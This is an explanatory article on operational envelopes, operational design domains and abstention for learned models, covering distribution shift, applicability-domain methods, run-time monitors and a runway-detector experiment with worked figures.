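# Operational envelopes and abstention for learned models

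## Why test results hold only under certain conditions

The operational envelope of a learned model is the stated conditions under which testing has shown that its outputs are fit to act on. A system abstains when it withholds an output, or declines to act on it, because those conditions don't hold or the model is likely to be wrong. Engineers use both where a wrong output could do damage, such as in cars that use cameras to detect pedestrians or aircraft that use them to find the runway. Both are needed because of how developers test learned models.

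### What a test score measures

A learned model is a function that a computer has fitted to examples. To build one that recognises runways, developers collect pictures labelled with the right answers, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs agree with most of those answers. People use this method when they cannot write the rule themselves, so the model has no well-defined specification. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, put this first among the difficulties of such models, because it makes the limits of their operation hard to find.

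So developers measure. They hold back some labelled examples, the test set, keep them out of training, and count how many the finished model gets wrong. The logic is that of an opinion poll. Call P the training distribution: the probability distribution from which, by assumption, the training data come. If the test examples come from P too, the share of errors among them estimates

error rate under P = probability that f(x) ≠ y, for an input x and its right answer y drawn from P,

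where f(x) is the model's output. With 100 errors in 1,000 test cases the estimate is 10%, give or take about one percentage point of sampling error (√(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0095). A test set ten times as large would cut that margin to about a third. It would do nothing for someone whose inputs come from a different distribution, since no other distribution appears anywhere in the calculation.

Suppose a model errs on 2% of daytime images and 30% of night images. On a test set that is 95% daytime, its error rate is 3.4%. A customer who drives half the time at night will see an error rate of 16%. The overall rate is higher because more of the images are taken at night, although the model's error rate on each kind of image is unchanged.

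Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) write in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that developers often assume training, test and run-time data all come from one distribution. This is called the closed-world assumption. Some statistical guarantees need only a weaker assumption, exchangeability. Well-known benchmark scores depend on part of the closed-world assumption. For example, Ferreira and colleagues report that the best image classifier of the time reached close to 91% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and add that the test images are assumed to share the distribution of the training images.

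How developers split their data also affects what a test score means. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a runway detector on synthetic aerial images and kept all images of any one runway in either the training set or the validation set. Images of the same runway are so alike that a random split would have leaked training data into the validation set. The score would then have measured how well the detector finds runways it has already seen, which is of little use to a pilot landing at an unfamiliar one.

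### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the model receives later. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) writes it as a difference between joint probabilities, P_test(x, y) ≠ P_train(x, y), so a change in the inputs, the right answers or the relation between them counts as a shift. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that does not come from the training distribution.

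Covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs, P(x), but not the correct answer for any given input, P(y | x). Causes include nightfall, fog and a new camera. Hodge and colleagues add a sensor mounting that wears and starts to vibrate, and a software module that supplies Celsius to a system designed for Fahrenheit. Such shifts can sharply reduce accuracy. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) took a standard network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, such as cat, truck and ship, and brightened its test images step by step. Accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. They point out that nothing in this series marks where the images stop belonging to the training distribution.

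Semantic shift is a change in the content of the input. For example, Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, has no category for dogs. If a dog crosses the road, a model trained on Cityscapes cannot label it correctly, even in a perfectly sharp image, because "dog" is not one of its possible outputs.

The terminology here is inconsistent across papers. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) associates semantic shift with new classes. Ferreira and colleagues call the dog a "novelty" and use "semantic shift" for familiar categories in unfamiliar form, such as an overturned truck, or people in winter coats for a pedestrian detector trained in summer. Wang and colleagues define it formally as a change in P(y | x) while P(x) stays fixed, which describes a change of labelling convention better than it describes the dog. Dario and colleagues use the term broadly for new objects, new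 attributes and odd interactions, and this is the most convenient definition.

The practical difference is whether the right answer can still be recovered. If an image is blurred, a backup sensor or some noise removal may recover it. For an unknown object, Ferreira and colleagues advise against any recovery plan that depends on a better estimate of the correct prediction.

### The flight envelope and its relatives

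The word "envelope" comes from aviation, where it means the combinations of conditions in which an aircraft can fly safely. One common version plots airspeed against load factor, which is the total load on the structure divided by the aircraft's weight, expressed in G. The US Federal Aviation Administration's pilot's handbook gives the example of a typical light aircraft. Its wing can produce at most 1 G of lift before stalling at 64 mph, 2 G at 92 mph, and 4.4 G at 137 mph, which is also the structure's limit. The aircraft must never exceed 225 mph.

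A pilot who pulls back hard on the controls at 100 mph will stall before overloading the airframe. At 160 mph the wing can produce about 6 G, and the same pull can bend the airframe. Whether a speed is safe therefore depends on the load. It also depends on altitude. Near an aircraft's ceiling, the stall speed is close to the speed at which buffeting begins, so the pilot has only a narrow range of safe speeds.

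According to the FAA handbook, each such diagram is valid only at a certain weight and altitude. Flaps, landing gear and uneven loading also affect it, so a single aircraft has a virtually unlimited number of diagrams, according to *By The Book*, a column from the American pilots' association AOPA. The Code of Federal Regulations' *14 C.F.R. § 25.333* (1964) requires adequate strength at every combination of airspeed and load factor on or inside the boundary, so passing at the highest speed and, separately, at the highest load would not satisfy it.

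Like an aircraft's flight envelope, a learned model's operational envelope is a set of combinations of conditions, and is itself valid only under certain conditions. But maximum lift grows with the square of airspeed, so an engineer who knows a few points on the curve can calculate the rest. No comparable law connects a vision model's error rate to the density of fog and the angle of the sun, so its error rate between two tested conditions remains unknown.

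Two other fields have similar concepts. Chemists who predict properties such as toxicity from a compound's molecular structure use the term applicability domain for the region of inputs in which they consider a model's predictions reliable. They usually set its boundaries around the compounds in the training data. Vehicle engineers use the term operational design domain (ODD) for the operating conditions a system or model is designed to function in. For Dario and colleagues' runway detector, these conditions include clear daylight, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and an aircraft inside a defined cone of approach.

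These terms describe different regions. An applicability domain is usually based on resemblance to the training data and an ODD on the designers' intention, while an operational envelope requires test results. Test pilots use "envelope" in a similar way, to mean the part of the design's capability that somebody has already flown. The regions can differ considerably. When Dario and colleagues compared the position and attitude of the aircraft in their 12,212 training images with the approach cone, only 7,868 of the images, about 64%, fell inside it, and they discarded the rest.

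### Like the training data, correct, safe to act on

Before using a model's output, someone might ask whether the input is like the training data, whether the output is correct, or whether acting on it is safe. People often mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

Correctness has a clean definition. Guérin and colleagues define the scope of a model f as

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) },

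where Ω(x) is the true answer for input x. Model scope belongs to one particular model. Retrain the network, or change its architecture, and the set changes although the training data have not. The trouble is that nobody can compute membership in service, because that would take the true answer, and anyone who had the true answer would not need the model. A monitor, the component that accepts or rejects each case at run time, has to work from indirect signs.

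Resemblance to the training data is one such sign, but Dario and colleagues measured a case where it misleads. They added artificial fog to 2,212 synthetic test images and ran a runway detector alongside a monitor. The monitor checks four simple properties of each image, such as brightness, and rejects images that fall outside the range found in training. In the heaviest fog, the detector erred on 29.3% of the images, by a strict standard of how closely its box must match the runway, compared with 20.2% without fog. It was still right on about 71%, but the monitor rejected nearly every image, including correctly detected ones that made up 66.6% of the whole set.

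The outputs for these images were mostly correct, even though the images were unlike the training data. But the stated operating conditions exclude fog, so nobody had shown that it was safe to act on those outputs, and an error rate near 30% is too high for landing an aircraft. Dario and colleagues consider it acceptable to reject many such images because these conditions are relatively rare, though how rare depends a good deal on the airport.

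The opposite mismatch, in which the model is wrong about an input that belongs with its training data, is more dangerous. The ten-class network in the study by Guérin and colleagues misclassified 127 of its own 50,000 training images, which are in-distribution by definition. They also simulated a perfect OOD detector, one that rejects every image from outside the original dataset and accepts every other. On test sets that mixed in images of unknown classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the model's errors in most experiments. It missed a larger share with altered images and deliberate attacks.

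Another approach is to look inside the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding a prediction when the internal representation lacks the features that the model's final stage has been shown to rely on. It, too, uses the phrase "out of model scope", but for this internal test. An input could pass the test and still get a wrong answer, so passing is only a sign of correctness and the test cannot replace the definition above.

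Safety depends on what the rest of the system does with the output. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, by Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), gives the example of an automated car that fails to detect a pedestrian on the sidewalk, which is an error but a less hazardous one than others. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the same point in its experiment by scoring a monitor on whether it intervenes only in hazardous situations. A situation can also be hazardous when the output is correct, as when a detector locates the runway perfectly while another aircraft is standing on it.

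### Abstention in numbers

When a system abstains, a fallback takes over: the vehicle stops, say, or a person decides the case. Two figures describe the result. The acceptance rate is the share of inputs on which the system does not abstain. The risk on accepted inputs is the error rate among the cases it did not reject. (The research literature on selective prediction calls them "coverage" and "selective risk".)

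Take a model that gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and a monitor that rejects 200 cases, of which 60 were errors.

| | Model correct | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Rejected | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The monitor accepts 800 of the 1,000 cases, an acceptance rate of 80%. Forty of the accepted cases are errors, so the error rate falls from 10% to 5%. Rejecting 200 cases at random would have removed only about 20 errors, leaving about 80 among 800 and an error rate still near 10%. The improvement comes entirely from rejecting cases where the model is wrong more often than average, in this example 30% of the time. A monitor that relies on the model's own confidence can do this only if the model is wrong more often when its confidence is low, which is why calibration matters.

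On the foggy runways, the monitor accepted about 5% of the images, and the detector was wrong on roughly 23% of those, compared with 29.3% with no monitor. The monitor removed nearly all the errors, but only because it rejected nearly all the images. The number of errors caught would make it look very effective if reported alone, so a report needs to give the acceptance rate and the risk on accepted inputs together.

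Neither figure measures what happens to the rejected cases. If a person takes over the 200 in the table and gets 20 wrong, the whole system makes 60 errors in 1,000. If the person makes as many errors on them as the model did, the total returns to 100. Some fallbacks also carry dangers that the model's error count does not include. Guerin and colleagues note that coverage and selective risk cannot represent cases where a wrong rejection makes the system less safe.

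## How the operating conditions are written down

Engineers write down operating conditions at two levels. System-level conditions describe the vehicle or machine and its surroundings, such as altitude, weather and time of day. Input-level conditions describe what reaches the model, such as the brightness of an image or the angle at which an object appears in it. Both are useful because different people and programs have to check them. A pilot can plan a flight around "daylight, no rain" but not around an average pixel value, while a program that receives only the image can compute that value but can't measure the weather directly.

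### Conditions on the system and on the image

In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues group the parameters of an aircraft's operational design domain (ODD) into environmental ones (temperature, wind, dust), operational ones (altitude, speed, pitch) and system health, which determines whether the model must keep working when, for example, a sensor has failed. Each parameter has a range of admissible values and, where relevant, a record of how often the values occur. Together, the ranges form a box with one dimension per parameter. The real ODD is often only part of that box, because some combinations of individually admissible values are inadmissible.

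A model's operating conditions can be narrower than those of the aircraft that carries it. For example, an aircraft may be fit to fly at night while its model is fit only for daytime. Torens, Gupta and colleagues, in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, flew a drone that used a camera to detect people on a landing spot. They limited the person detector to altitudes of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second, and pitch and roll of up to 10 degrees either way. The limits are based on how the flight affects the image. People look too small from above 50 metres and too big from below 20, high speed can blur the image, and tilting changes the perspective. The training data also came from flights within these limits.

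Renault uses a model to sort photographs of car-body welds into sound and defective, so that human inspectors have fewer to check. The model's operating conditions are written as limits on the image. According to the European Trustworthy AI Foundation's *Renault Welding inspection*, brightness must lie between 60 and 140, the weld may appear rotated by up to 10 degrees either way, and the part may be shifted by 5 millimetres, or about 100 pixels. The model must return "unknown" for any image outside these limits, and the photograph then goes to an operator.

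Even a list this short can contain inconsistencies and gaps. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026) presents the weld inspection to railway engineers as a simple example of an ODD, but with a rotation limit of 30 degrees. The page it cites, Confiance AI's *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge*, gives 10 degrees, as the foundation does. A weld photographed at 20 degrees would meet only the 30-degree limit. No version sets a limit on blur. The specification notes only that blur can vary, so no amount of it puts an image outside the ODD. The brightness limits are in lumens, which measure the output of a light source, so whoever programs the check must first find out how the project calculates brightness from a photograph.

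Somebody also has to connect each written condition to a measurement. The drone's specification gave altitude above the ground, but its flight log recorded it in millimetres above sea level. In the monitoring program that Torens and colleagues generated, the limits of 20 and 50 metres became 200 and 230, because 180 metres were added for the height of the ground. For "light rain", they quote a rule from an earlier specification language that requires a droplet size below one and a rain rate below two. Other terms are harder to translate. A specification can list cobblestone as a road surface even if the vehicle's sensors have trouble telling it from concrete. If no sensor measures a condition, or the sensor fails, nobody can determine whether the system is within its ODD, and Torens and colleagues conclude that the model then cannot be used safely.

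### Kinds of data inside and outside the limits

Once the limits are set, developers can sort data by how it relates to them. Kaakai and colleagues illustrate their categories with a model that works during takeoff. The specification covers speeds from Mach 0 to 0.4 (Mach 1 is the speed of sound) and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. It applies to what they call the machine learning constituent, which is the model together with the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. The model's own altitude range starts at sea level because, in the example, there is too little data on takeoffs from lower altitudes.

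| Category | Meaning | Example for the takeoff model |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Correct data in the interior of the ODD | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | Exactly one parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft |
| Feasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, in a combination the design must handle | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft |
| Infeasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, in a combination outside the ODD | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft, where there are no runways |
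| Outlier | Data outside the ODD | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft |
| Inlier | Data that an error has moved inside the ODD | The same point, with its altitude wrongly scaled to 2,000 ft |
| Novelty | Data inside the ODD only because the specification lacks a parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft in air warmer than in the training data |

A point's category depends on whether it is assessed for the model or for the constituent. For example, Mach 0.4 at −1,300 feet is an outlier for the model but a feasible corner case for the constituent, so the surrounding software has to detect it and send it to another function.

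Inliers and novelties are troublesome because both pass a check of the listed parameters. Kaakai and colleagues suggest detecting inliers by comparing independent inputs, and a second altimeter could expose the wrong altitude. Novelties are harder to catch. In the example, the model responds as if the aircraft were flying at Mach 0.225, because air temperature affects the Mach number and nobody listed temperature. Kaakai and colleagues argue that if a run-time check could detect the problem, the specification would already include the relevant parameter and the point would not be a novelty. Sometimes the model's output leaves its permitted range, which reveals the problem. Otherwise, engineers have to find the missing parameter during development or learn of it once the system is in service.

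Limits can also be too tight. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff. If the designers meant to include these aircraft, they should have specified a higher limit, perhaps Mach 0.5.

### Four boundaries around the same data

Developers can draw a boundary around the training data, as chemists usually do, instead of asking experts for limits. There are several ways to draw it, and they give different boundaries even with two variables.

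Suppose a drone's model was trained on data from 18 flights. Nine were low and slow, one for each combination of altitude (10, 20 or 30 metres) and speed (1, 2 or 3 metres per second). The other nine were high and fast, one for each combination of 70, 80 or 90 metres and 7, 8 or 9 metres per second. Altitude in tens of metres and speed in metres per second both range from 1 to 9.

The simplest boundary is one range for altitude and another for speed, which allows any flight where both values lie between 1 and 9. The convex hull is a tighter boundary, the smallest convex region that contains all the data. In two dimensions, it is shaped like a rubber band stretched around the points.

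Leverage measures distance from the centre of the data and takes account of correlation between the variables. Its formula is

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x,

where x lists the new point's values, with a 1 in front, and X is the table of training points in the same form. The usual cut-off, as given in *Development of a QSAR model for predicting PPARα activation by PFAS*, is h* = 3(p + 1)/n for p variables and n training points, which is three times the average leverage of the training points. (QSAR, for quantitative structure–activity relationship, is the chemists' name for a model that predicts a compound's properties from its structure.) Here h* = 3 × 3/18 = 0.5, and the formula reduces to

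h = 1/18 + (u + v)²/672 + (u − v)²/24,

where u and v are the differences between the new flight's altitude and speed and their averages, which are both 5. Altitude and speed rose together in the training flights, so a flight that is high but slow gets a large h.

The density method puts a bump on every training point and adds up the bumps' heights at the new point. Here, each bump has height exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance to the training point, and the cut-off is an arbitrary 1. The four methods treat four new flights as follows.

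| New flight | Ranges | Hull | Leverage (limit 0.5) | Density (minimum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m, 2.5 m/s | inside | inside | 0.09, inside | 4.4, inside |
| 90 m, 1 m/s | inside | outside | 2.72, outside | about 0, outside |
| 50 m, 5 m/s | inside | inside | 0.06, inside | 0.04, outside |
| 93 m, 9.3 m/s | outside | outside | 0.17, inside | 2.1, inside |

The flight at 90 metres and 1 metre per second lies within both ranges, but it is six units from the nearest training flight, while neighbouring training flights are one unit apart. The flight at 50 metres and 5 metres per second is at the exact centre of the training data, in a region with no training flights. It has the lowest possible leverage, and only the density method rejects it. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (Schultz, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of points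 on a circle, whose hull includes the empty middle.

Density has a weakness too, because somebody must choose the width of the bumps and the cut-off. The lowest density at any of the 18 training flights is about 3.0. A developer who used that as the cut-off would reject the flight at 93 metres, even though it is hardly different from a flight in the training data.

The methods disagree about as much on real chemicals. Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues (2012), in *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models*, used a model that predicts how strongly compounds build up in living things from five molecular properties. Of 95 test compounds, separate ranges rejected none, a distance closely related to leverage rejected six, the hull rejected 22 and density rejected 29. The model's errors were slightly smaller on the hull's 22 compounds than on the rest,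 so rejecting them did not help. The model also did better on the six compounds rejected by the distance, but its errors were larger on those rejected by density. On a second set of 108 compounds, less similar to the training data, the hull rejected 31 and density rejected 46, and errors were clearly larger on both groups.

For models that predict properties of materials, Schultz and colleagues measure density around the training data and choose the cut-off according to the size of the errors on held-out groups of data. Low density generally went with large errors and unreliable uncertainty estimates. A boundary set this way is closer to an operational envelope than one based on resemblance alone.

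### Why the hull fails in many dimensions

An image has one dimension for every pixel value, often many thousands. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that with more than about 100 dimensions, a new point almost never falls inside the hull of the training data. A point is outside the hull if it is more extreme than all the data in even one direction, and a high-dimensional space has a great many directions. The paper cites a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the hull of N others goes to zero if N stays below 2^(d/2)/d. For d = 100, that threshold is about 11 trillion.

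Most test images fall outside the training hull even in the compressed space that a trained network learns. Balestriero and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, with about a million training images and a network that represents each image as 512 numbers. When they picked 10 of those numbers at random, 90% of test images fell inside the hull. The share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also reports test images outside the hull in a learned space of 64 dimensions.

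Image classifiers do well on many of these test images, so being outside the hull is a poor sign of error, though distance from the hull may still be informative. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) found that the test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, lie outside the training hull but much closer to it than random points do.

A hull drawn around raw pixels would reject almost every input. An envelope over a few named parameters, such as altitude and brightness, avoids this problem, but it ignores parameters that nobody named, and novel conditions arise from those.

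### Deriving the conditions from records

For complex systems, experts may be unable to say in advance how the parameters limit one another. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) uses the density idea in a procedure for building an ODD from data recorded during operation.

1. Engineers label each record as inside or outside the intended conditions, and set aside some of the inside records for calibration.
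2. The program merges inside records that differ by less than the resolution of the recording equipment. Otherwise a state that the aircraft visited a thousand times would count a thousand times.
3. Every remaining inside record becomes an anchor, surrounded by a bell-shaped function αᵢ that equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 further away. The bell is wide where other anchors are close, up to √(ln N) times the median gap between neighbours for N anchors, and narrow where the anchor is isolated.
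4. The program combines the bells into one score, α(x) = 1 − ∏(1 − αᵢ(x)). If two anchors contribute 0.5 and 0.4 and the others nothing, the score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7.
5. If a record labelled as outside scores above a set limit, the program shrinks the bell that contributes most to it, and repeats this until all such records score below the limit.
6. The calibration records determine the minimum score for being inside. For a budget of 10%, the program picks a minimum that at most about 10% of future inside records should miss, if they resemble the calibration records.

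Christensen and colleagues tried this on a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions by climbing or descending, which already had an independently specified ODD. With 622,110 anchors, more than 99% of the test states that the procedure accepted were inside the ODD, compared with 79% for a rule that accepts everything. But at the 10% budget, it accepted only 59% of the test states that were inside. The budget holds for states distributed as they were in the recordings, whereas the test states covered the parameter ranges more widely, including large areas absent from the recordings.

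The new procedure was much better than the hull at rejecting points from a region it was meant to exclude. When the researchers removed all records from one region and tested points there, the hull wrongly accepted 55% of them and the new procedure accepted 4.2%. After they added the region's points as outside records, the new procedure's rate fell to 0.55%.

It is less dependable when data are sparse. In an artificial example with five variables and a fixed minimum score of 0.5, the derived region overlapped the true one by at most 3% with the standard width of the bells, and by up to 59% with narrower ones. (Overlap here is the volume the two regions share, divided by the volume they cover together.)

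A more basic limitation is that the result shows where records are dense, which may not be where operation is safe. A dangerous condition stays inside the ODD if crews often flew in it and the engineers did not label it as outside. A harmless condition that nobody recorded is left out.

### Human terms and the network's errors

In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid object to relying on conditions written in human terms. People list conditions such as fog and rain because people find them difficult. A neural network works on arrays of numbers, and its output may change because of something no person would think to list. They show a picture in which an object detector labelled street art on a building as a bus. A limit on rain or darkness would not have excluded that scene. In their view, tightening the written conditions and testing more unusual cases will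 "plug a few more holes" and may give engineers false confidence.

The foggy runways described earlier give this some support, since the detector was still right on most images in fog, which its ODD excludes. Similarly, defining light rain by droplet size and rain rate makes the term measurable, but it doesn't show that the network's error rate changes at the chosen threshold.

Ryan and McDermid propose to design the model from the human description, then probe the trained model to find where it fails, and use the results to revise the description and build better monitors. They say they are unsure how feasible this is. One difficulty is translating findings from inside the network back into terms a safety engineer can use. Another is that each retraining may change those findings.

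A system needs both written conditions and data monitoring because they serve different purposes. Before departure, when there are no images to monitor, a crew has to decide whether to fly. Records also cannot be used to exclude a dangerous condition that they do not contain, which is why Christensen and colleagues present their method as a supplement to expert specification. Ryan and McDermid start from a human description too, so the disagreement is mostly about where to focus effort. They are right that a written list of conditions is weak evidence about the model until somebody has measured the model's errors on both sides of each limit.

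### Who requires a written envelope

The widely used definition of an ODD in automated driving comes from J3016, a standard of the engineering society SAE, with restrictions on environment, geography and time of day as examples. The international standard ISO 34503 (2023) sets out how to describe these conditions. UN Regulation No. 157, a binding rule on automated lane keeping in force since 2021, uses the same concept.

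The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has adopted the ODD in its guidance on machine learning. Its 2024 concept paper adds a separate operational domain for the whole system, so developers describe conditions at both levels. Kaakai and colleagues wrote their categories as reference terms for an aviation standard that SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE were developing together. At the time, aviation standards had no process for developing and validating a model's ODD, or for verifying that the data cover it. Railways have had their own specification, DIN DKE SPEC 99004, since May 2025.

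The EU AI Act applies across industries, and Lefebvre Renard and colleagues expect many railway applications to fall into its high-risk category. In the text adopted in 2024, Article 13 requires the instructions for use of a high-risk system to state its intended purpose, the accuracy found in testing, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy. Article 15 requires providers to declare the accuracy levels and metrics in those instructions. These requirements cover much of what an operational envelope contains, but a provider could comply without giving a numerical limit for each condition.

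Chemistry has the longest experience with such a requirement. In November 2004 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted five principles for models proposed for regulatory use, and the third is "a defined domain of applicability". REACH, the EU chemicals law in force since 2007, allows predictions from such models where experimental data are lacking, if the user can justify the model's validity.

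*A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models*, which covers models of thyroid hormone disruption, found that 32 of them, about 37%, still had no explicitly defined domain. It also notes that no single method of defining one is universally accepted. Two developers could therefore define different domains for the same model, one that includes all 95 of Sahigara and colleagues' test compounds and one that excludes 29 of them.

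## Detecting inputs outside the envelope

A written envelope has no effect until a monitor checks inputs against it, and a monitor might reject three kinds of input. Let C be the set of inputs that meet the stated conditions of the operational design domain (ODD), I the set that belongs to the training distribution, and D_f the model scope, the set on which the model f is correct. An input violates the stated conditions if it is outside C, is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is outside I, and is outside the model's scope if it is outside D_f.

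None of these implies another. Take a detector of traffic signs for European roads in daylight, adapted from an example by Hodge and colleagues.

| Meets the stated conditions | From the training distribution | Model correct | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | A common sign that the model failed to learn |
| yes | no | yes | A familiar sign photographed with a new camera |
| yes | no | no | A new European sign, absent from the training data |
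| no | no | no | A Chinese sign |
| no | yes | yes | A night photograph like some that slipped into the training data |

Hodge and colleagues also mention a sign so rare that only a few training images show it, and place it outside the region the model covers. The sign is in-distribution by the definition above, since the training distribution produced it, but a monitor that looks for unusual inputs would probably reject it.

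Dario and colleagues first identify violations of the ODD, then OOD inputs within the ODD, then errors on the remaining inputs, to avoid counting any input twice. They depict the training distribution as wholly inside the ODD, because developers should collect training data that represents the stated conditions. Their own training set met this condition only after they discarded the images from outside the landing cone.

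### A monitor for each target

A monitor can check the envelope's stated conditions by applying rules to sensor values. Dario and colleagues' monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the landing cone.

| Parameter | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the track | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |
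| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° |

If any value is outside its range, the monitor rejects the image before the model processes it. It would reject an image taken from an aircraft on a perfect path but rolled by 12 degrees. The monitor checks only the cone, because the dataset has no records of weather or lighting.

Engineers can read such rules, which makes errors easier to find. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) sets numerical ranges for automated parking. For example, rain counts as heavy from 0.77 centimetres per hour, and the worst of five fog levels is visibility below 60 metres. The paper then refines the limits with a decision tree, an algorithm that learned thresholds from simulated drives. As printed, the learned rules conflict. Under the same lighting, fog and sun limits,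 one rule puts every speed above 43.79 km/h outside the ODD, while another puts speeds above 56.64 km/h inside it if the rain is below a certain level. In heavier rain, visibility below about 2,600 metres counts as inside the ODD and better visibility as outside. These problems are visible in the printed rules but would be much harder to find inside a neural network.

The second monitor, the one that rejected the foggy runways, checks for OOD inputs and needs only the image. A program computes four properties of every training image: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges. It fits a smooth curve to the values of each property and marks off the extremes, for instance the outermost 1%. A new image fails if any of its four values is extreme. This causes some false alarms, since excluding 1% of the training images on each property can exclude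 up to 4% in total. Each property is checked separately, so an unusual combination of ordinary values passes. A truck parked on the runway would hardly change any of the four properties, so the method is better suited to detecting changes in image quality than new objects.

The third monitor looks for signs that the model is wrong. It puts boxes around the internal values that accompanied correct outputs:

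1. Run the trained model on the training images. For each runway it reports, record the numbers in the last layer before the output, called logits.
2. Discard the records that belong to wrong detections.
3. Divide the remaining records into groups of similar ones.
4. For each group, store the smallest and largest value of each logit. These limits form a box.
5. In service, accept a detection if its logits fall inside at least one box.

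Suppose there are two logits and one group, and three correct detections gave (2, 5), (3, 6) and (4, 5). The box runs from 2 to 4 and from 5 to 6. If a wrong detection at (9, 1) had stayed in the data, the box would run from 2 to 9 and from 1 to 6, and would accept a new detection at (7, 2), which resembles none of the correct ones. Guérin and colleagues measured the benefit of step 2 for a simple box monitor without the grouping, on 54 combinations of test set and network. On average, the share of errors that the monitor rejected rose from 75% to 77%, while the share of its rejections that were errors stayed at about 68%. The gain is small but consistent, and step 2 has no drawback.

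### Scores from inside a classifier

Most published detectors compute a single score for each input and compare it with a threshold. (How to choose the threshold is a matter for calibration.) Suppose a classifier gives logits f₁ to f_K for its K classes. Three common scores are

softmax confidence = maxₖ exp(fₖ) / Σ_c exp(f_c),

energy score = log Σ_c exp(f_c),

feature distance = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

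The last formula is the Mahalanobis distance. Here z is the vector of features, the internal values from which the final layer computes the logits. μ_c is the average feature vector of class c in training, and Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the features' covariance matrix. Σ⁻¹ makes a deviation count for less in directions where the training features vary a lot. A low confidence, a low energy score or a large distance leads to rejection.

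Confidence depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of (5, 1, 0) give a confidence of 0.976, and so do logits of (2, −2, −3), which are each 3 lower, but the energy score drops from 5.0 to 2.0. An input that activates every class weakly can therefore have high confidence and a low energy score.

Papers usually present all three as OOD detectors. Dario and colleagues classify them as monitors of model scope, because an abnormal score could come from an unusual input or from the model processing an ordinary one incorrectly, and the score doesn't show which.

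### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues tested the cone rules, the image-property limits and the logit boxes on one runway detector. They trained a small version of YOLO, a family of object detectors, on 6,410 images of 22 runways, all within the cone. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images, some from outside the cone, each showing one of 79 other runways. A detection counted as correct if the overlap between its box and the true box was at least 70% of the total area they covered. An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway or made a false detection.

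All figures in the table below are percentages. The first three columns of results give the shares of all test images that Dario and colleagues report, and the last two are calculated from these.

| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected | Acceptance rate | Risk on accepted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 100 | 20.2 |
| Cone | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 79.5 | 19.6 |
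| Image properties | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 80.9 | 19.9 |
| Logit boxes | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 89.4 | 18.1 |
| Cone + properties | 7.4 | 12.7 | 27.5 | 65.1 | 19.5 |
| Cone + boxes | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 72.3 | 17.6 |
| Properties + boxes | 7.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 | 72.7 | 18.0 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 59.2 | 17.7 |

With all three monitors, undetected errors fall from 20.2% to 10.5% of all images, mostly because the detector is used on fewer images. The monitors accept only 59.2% of images and wrongly reject 31.1%. Among the accepted images, 10.5 / 59.2 = 17.7% are errors, only 2.5 percentage points fewer than with no monitor. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have reduced undetected errors to about 12.0%.

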